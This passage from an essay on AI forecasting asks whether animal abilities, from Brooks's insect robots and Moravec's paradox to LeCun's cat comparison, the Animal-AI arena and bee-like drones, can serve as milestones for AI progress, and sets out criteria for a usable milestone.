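The first stage didn't arrive on time, even though computers were powerful enough. Ordinary personal computers passed 10,000 MIPS well before 2020, and a gaming graphics card now exceeds 10 million MIPS, the monkey's level in the table. Yet in 2020 nobody could buy a robot that would do almost any simple chore. In 1999, when he still expected the lizard stage by 2010, Moravec wrote that if robots had enough computing power and still lacked some animal skill, researchers would have to find out what brains have that computers don't. The explanation could also be more ordinary, such as poor hands, unreliable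 software or too little training data.

### Brooks's robot insects

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also thought AI should start with insects, but he cared less about computing power. In 1984 he spent a month in Thailand, where he passed the time watching insects. As he recalls in MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks*, some had as few as 100,000 neurons. The insects still moved around far better than the robots of the day, one of which could avoid obstacles but took 15 minutes to travel a metre.

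Brooks thought the field was wrong to start by trying to copy complicated forms of intelligence that had taken evolution a very long time to produce. "I wanted to recapitulate phylogeny in a single robot," he told Times Higher Education in the article *He saw that it was good*. Phylogeny is the evolutionary history of a species, so he meant that a robot should acquire its abilities in roughly the order animals did.

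Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes how he built his robots' control systems in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself, and engineers add new layers without changing the old ones. Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, could at first only stand up. Further layers let it walk without sensing anything, adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and finally follow people by their body heat. A smaller robot called Squirt hid in dark corners and, after a noise stopped, moved towards where it had come from. Squirt's whole control program took up 1,300 bytes.

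These robots are good evidence that simple animal-like behaviour needs very little computation. Brooks also argued that language and reason must be "rather simple" once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. Like Moravec, he based his argument on the time evolution took. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old.

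Brooks considered the objection that evolution may have sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and work on symbols directly. He replied that this had been tried with mobile robots, and that the ones relying on symbols performed worse than his. But that comparison covers only robots, so it doesn't show that a program with no body needs an insect's abilities before it can do mathematics.

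Evolutionary time also can't be a general measure of difficulty. At Moravec's rate, with robots advancing ten million times as fast as evolution, engineers would cover the 2.5 million years of human existence in three months and everything since the invention of writing in about four hours. How long evolution took to produce an ability depends on when animals first had a use for it, how long their generations were and what bodies they already had, none of which limits an engineer.

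Brooks admitted that both his approach to AI and the symbolic one relied on hope. Researchers who worked with symbols had produced sophisticated reasoning in very simple settings and hoped it would carry over to messy ones, while he had produced simple behaviour in messy settings and hoped it would carry over to harder tasks. His hope partly came true when he helped create the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that sold widely, but the later stages haven't followed. The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) reports that Brooks doesn't expect general-purpose humanoid robots in homes soon and thinks they aren't safe enough to be around people.

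### Moravec's paradox

Machines have mostly acquired abilities in the opposite order from animals. In 1959, a program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM proved theorems in geometry. During the following decade, computers with cameras and mechanical arms took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black table, and often failed at a task a toddler could do much better. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, are often easier for computers than tasks that people find effortless, such as seeing and walking.

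Moravec's explanation was that people are poor judges of difficulty. Our ancestors depended on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do both extremely well without noticing the effort. Long calculation is recent, and our brains are badly suited to it. If someone could rewire the neurons involved into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would perform a trillion calculations a second. That is a million times as many as the computers researchers used in the 1970s, which seemed far better than people at arithmetic.

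The early computers were clumsy because they were very weak machines. They lacked general intelligence and did the few things for which weakness hardly mattered.

That explanation works less well for current AI. Learned systems now prove research theorems, and they use an enormous amount of computation to do so. A better explanation of why they reached mathematics before housework is that they learn from whatever people can supply. The internet contains trillions of words, including a great deal of mathematics, and a computer can check a proof. Nothing similar exists for folding laundry. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, note that robotics data is expensive to collect whether it comes from real robots or from simulations, and that existing collections lean towards a few tasks. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language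 models.)

If this is right, the order in which AI acquires abilities depends largely on data and feedback, and could change if somebody found a cheap way to collect data about movement. There is no particular reason to expect it to match the order in which animals evolved.

Another problem with arranging animals in a line is that insects, mice and monkeys are all alive today, and none descends from another. A honeybee's navigation isn't an early version of anything people do. Each species has abilities that suit its way of life, and a machine could match some of a bee's and some of a monkey's without being at the level of either. Brooks's title, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", makes a similar point, since elephants are plainly intelligent. By the same reasoning, a machine's failure to forage like a bee is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

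A single scale of animal stages can't describe current AI, which hasn't reached the level of an insect in some abilities and has passed the level of most mathematicians in others. A fly finds food, courts, fights and escapes from danger with one body and one tiny brain, and no robot can do everything a fly does.

### LeCun's cat

The best-known recent comparison with an animal comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He told the Observer in February 2024 that a cat "can understand the physical world, can plan complex actions" (reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, 2024). He added that cats can remember and can reason to some extent, and that they do both much better than the biggest language models. He believed that AI would eventually reach the human level, but that this might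 take a lot longer than most researchers thought, and that AI had not yet reached even the level of a cat.

The comparison spread quickly. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat", which Mind Matters quotes. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he still considered large language models a dead end.

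LeCun's claim about reasoning looks much weaker than it did in 2024, because language models have since solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts. His claim about the physical world may well still be true. A cat can judge a jump onto a shelf it has never seen, and it is hard to name a robot that moves through an unfamiliar house as well. But LeCun didn't propose a test, so nobody can say how far machines are behind cats, or whether the gap has narrowed since 2024.

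He also gave no reason in the interview to think that AI must match a cat before it can match a person at intellectual work. One possible reason is that people may need their understanding of the physical world to plan and run experiments, so an AI without it might never replace a scientist. But that is a claim about scientific work, and researchers could test it directly by giving AI experiments to run.

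### The embodied Turing test

Neuroscientists and AI researchers, including LeCun, proposed a more definite version of the idea, the embodied Turing test, in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023). Alan Turing's original test requires a machine to pass for a person in a written conversation. The embodied test requires an artificial animal to deal with its physical surroundings as skilfully as the living one does, and each species has its own version. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

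They chose abilities that people share with other animals because they believe our more recent abilities, including language, are built on them. This is close to Brooks's view. Language models are evidence against the strongest form of that view, since they learned language without having a body. The weaker claim, that a machine would need these abilities to work in the physical world, is much easier to defend.

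The worm-driven virtual fly walks realistically, but it can't find food, avoid predators or court, so it would fail most other parts of a test of fly behaviour. A broad test is harder to pass with a controller trained for one behaviour, but it is also harder to score. A beaver's dam, for example, can be better or worse in many ways, and someone has to decide how much each of them matters.

### Animal tests in a virtual arena

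The Animal-AI environment is a cheaper approach that doesn't need robots. In a simulated three-dimensional arena, a program has to reach "food", often behind walls, up ramps or across dangerous areas. Many of the tasks come from experiments on animal cognition. In a detour task, the program can see the food through a transparent barrier but has to move away from it to get round the barrier. In a test of object permanence, the food rolls out of sight and the program has to search where it went.

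*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that the environment's creators ran in 2019. Entrants could train their programs in the arena but couldn't see the test tasks in advance, so the programs had to learn something general about space and objects. Even the winner failed more than half of the tasks.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on some of the tasks, to find out how hard the tasks were. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were much better at making detours, working out where the food had to be by ruling out other places, and remembering objects they could no longer see. Both groups did badly when they had to use tools.

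*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) later tested several language models in the arena, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models received pictures of the arena and replied with commands to turn or move. They completed some of the tasks without special training, which is impressive for systems built mainly to handle text, but children did better.

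These models are more than two years old, and later ones are far more capable, so the scores show little about AI in late 2026. The more lasting weakness is that the programs were compared with children and other programs, not with animals. The results can show that a program is worse than a seven-year-old at detours, but not that it matches a mouse or a crow, even though crows have faced similar problems in laboratories. A crow uses its own eyes and body, while a program in the arena steers a simple object by pressing virtual buttons. Removing the body makes the test easier to run, but it also removes much of what makes the task difficult for an animal.

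### What animal tasks reveal about machines

Even if animals don't mark stages on the way to human-level AI, their abilities can expose weaknesses in AI systems that written tests miss. Marshall and Barron argue this using the honeybee, whose brain is about a cubic millimetre in size and, by their estimate, has fewer than half a billion synapses. Yet a bee can find its way over several kilometres, collect food from scattered flowers that come and go, tell other bees where the food is and help raise the next generation.

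Language models with 8 to 405 billion parameters have roughly 16 to 800 times as many parameters as a bee has synapses. Even a small one can take 20 gigabytes of memory, so a robot that uses it must either carry a powerful graphics processor or be controlled over a wireless connection. A bee does all its computing on board and uses very little power.

They argue that part of the difference comes from structure. Separate regions of an insect's brain specialise in smell, vision and direction. One region detects the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which shows where the sun is, and passes the result to a circuit that tracks the insect's heading. A transformer starts with no such specialised parts and has to learn everything from data.

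Their comparison of training times is less fair. A bee can navigate well after only about 20 minutes of flights around the hive, and Marshall and Barron say that the contrast with a transformer's long training "could not be greater". As with the bees in the maze, this comparison leaves out the evolution of the bee's brain. They also wrote in 2024 that transformers do no reasoning, which is hard to defend now that such models prove new theorems. Marshall is affiliated with a robotics company, Opteran Technologies, and he and Barron favour building robots with insect-like circuits, so they are likely to stress what transformers do badly.

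The points about energy and reliability don't depend on any of that. Reliability is probably the more important of the two, because written benchmarks measure it so badly. In Moravec's experience, customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or ran over somebody's foot, but they would forgive one failure in six months. Suppose a robot makes one decision every second, day and night, and any bad decision could leave it stuck. To fail only once in six months, it can make only one serious mistake in about 16 million decisions. A benchmark with a thousand questions can't distinguish a system that reliable from one that fails once a day, because both would probably get full marks.

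Some recent robots match parts of what insects do. In *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (2024), van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon describe a 56-gram drone that finds its way home using occasional snapshots, as some insects are thought to do. It could retrace routes of up to 100 metres, storing each one in less than a kilobyte of memory. *Acrobatics at the insect scale* (Kim, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a flapping-wing robot, lighter than a paperclip, that can hover for about 1,000 seconds and turn somersaults. It is powered and controlled through a cable.

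The drone navigates and the flapping robot flies, but a bee does both while carrying its own energy supply. Comparisons with animals are useful for finding gaps like this. The drone's tiny memory also suggests, as Squirt did, that some insect abilities need very little computation once someone finds the right method.

### What makes an animal milestone usable

A claim that AI is "at insect level" could mean almost anything. Moravec's example of insectlike behaviour in 2003 was RoboCup, a football tournament for robots, where the best teams had begun to pass and block. No insect plays football, and the smaller robots relied on an outside computer that watched the whole field through an overhead camera. To be usable in a forecast, an animal milestone should have four things:

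- a named task, with a rule for scoring it
- a machine whose body and senses are close enough to the animal's that neither has an unfair advantage
- a score that researchers have recorded from real animals on the same task
- a reason to think that machines which pass will soon be able to do some other particular thing

Forecasters usually neglect the last of these, a reason to think that reaching the milestone predicts later advances. A milestone that predicts nothing further may be a fine engineering goal, but it can't help forecasters estimate when later advances will come. The reason could be a track record, for instance if robots that passed one test had usually passed a harder one within a few years. It could also be a shared mechanism, if both tasks depend on the same method.

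Finding the way home as well as a bee does could be a good milestone for AI. Researchers would give a small drone 20 minutes to fly around its base, the time a bee needs to learn its surroundings. They would then carry it up to several kilometres away, release it and see whether it returned. The drone would have to do all its computing on board, see no more sharply than a bee and navigate without satellite positioning. Biologists can release bees at the same places and record how many get back and how long they take. If the drone did as well as the bees, there would be some reason to expect drones that can search for flowers and return with their locations, because that task relies on the same ability to get home. Nobody has run this exact comparison, but it requires no new science.

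The honeybee maze in Shor's comparison meets some of the same conditions, since it had a named task and a score recorded from real bees. However, the machine classified isolated pictures while the bees flew through a maze, and its success was no reason to expect any particular next ability.

LeCun's cat comparison fails on all four counts. Understanding the physical world is not a task, a language model has no body to compare with a cat's, and LeCun gave no cat's score for a machine to beat. He also didn't say what a machine at cat level would be able to do next. If a company announced in 2027 that its model had reached the level of a cat, nobody could show that the claim was wrong, and forecasters would have no reason to change their predicted dates.

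Someone could narrow the claim to one thing that cats do well, such as crossing a cluttered room they have never seen and jumping onto a high shelf. They could film cats doing it, then test a four-legged robot of the same size in the same room. If the robot succeeded as often as the cats, that would encourage anyone planning to use robots in houses, but it would have no obvious bearing on when AI could do a lawyer's work.
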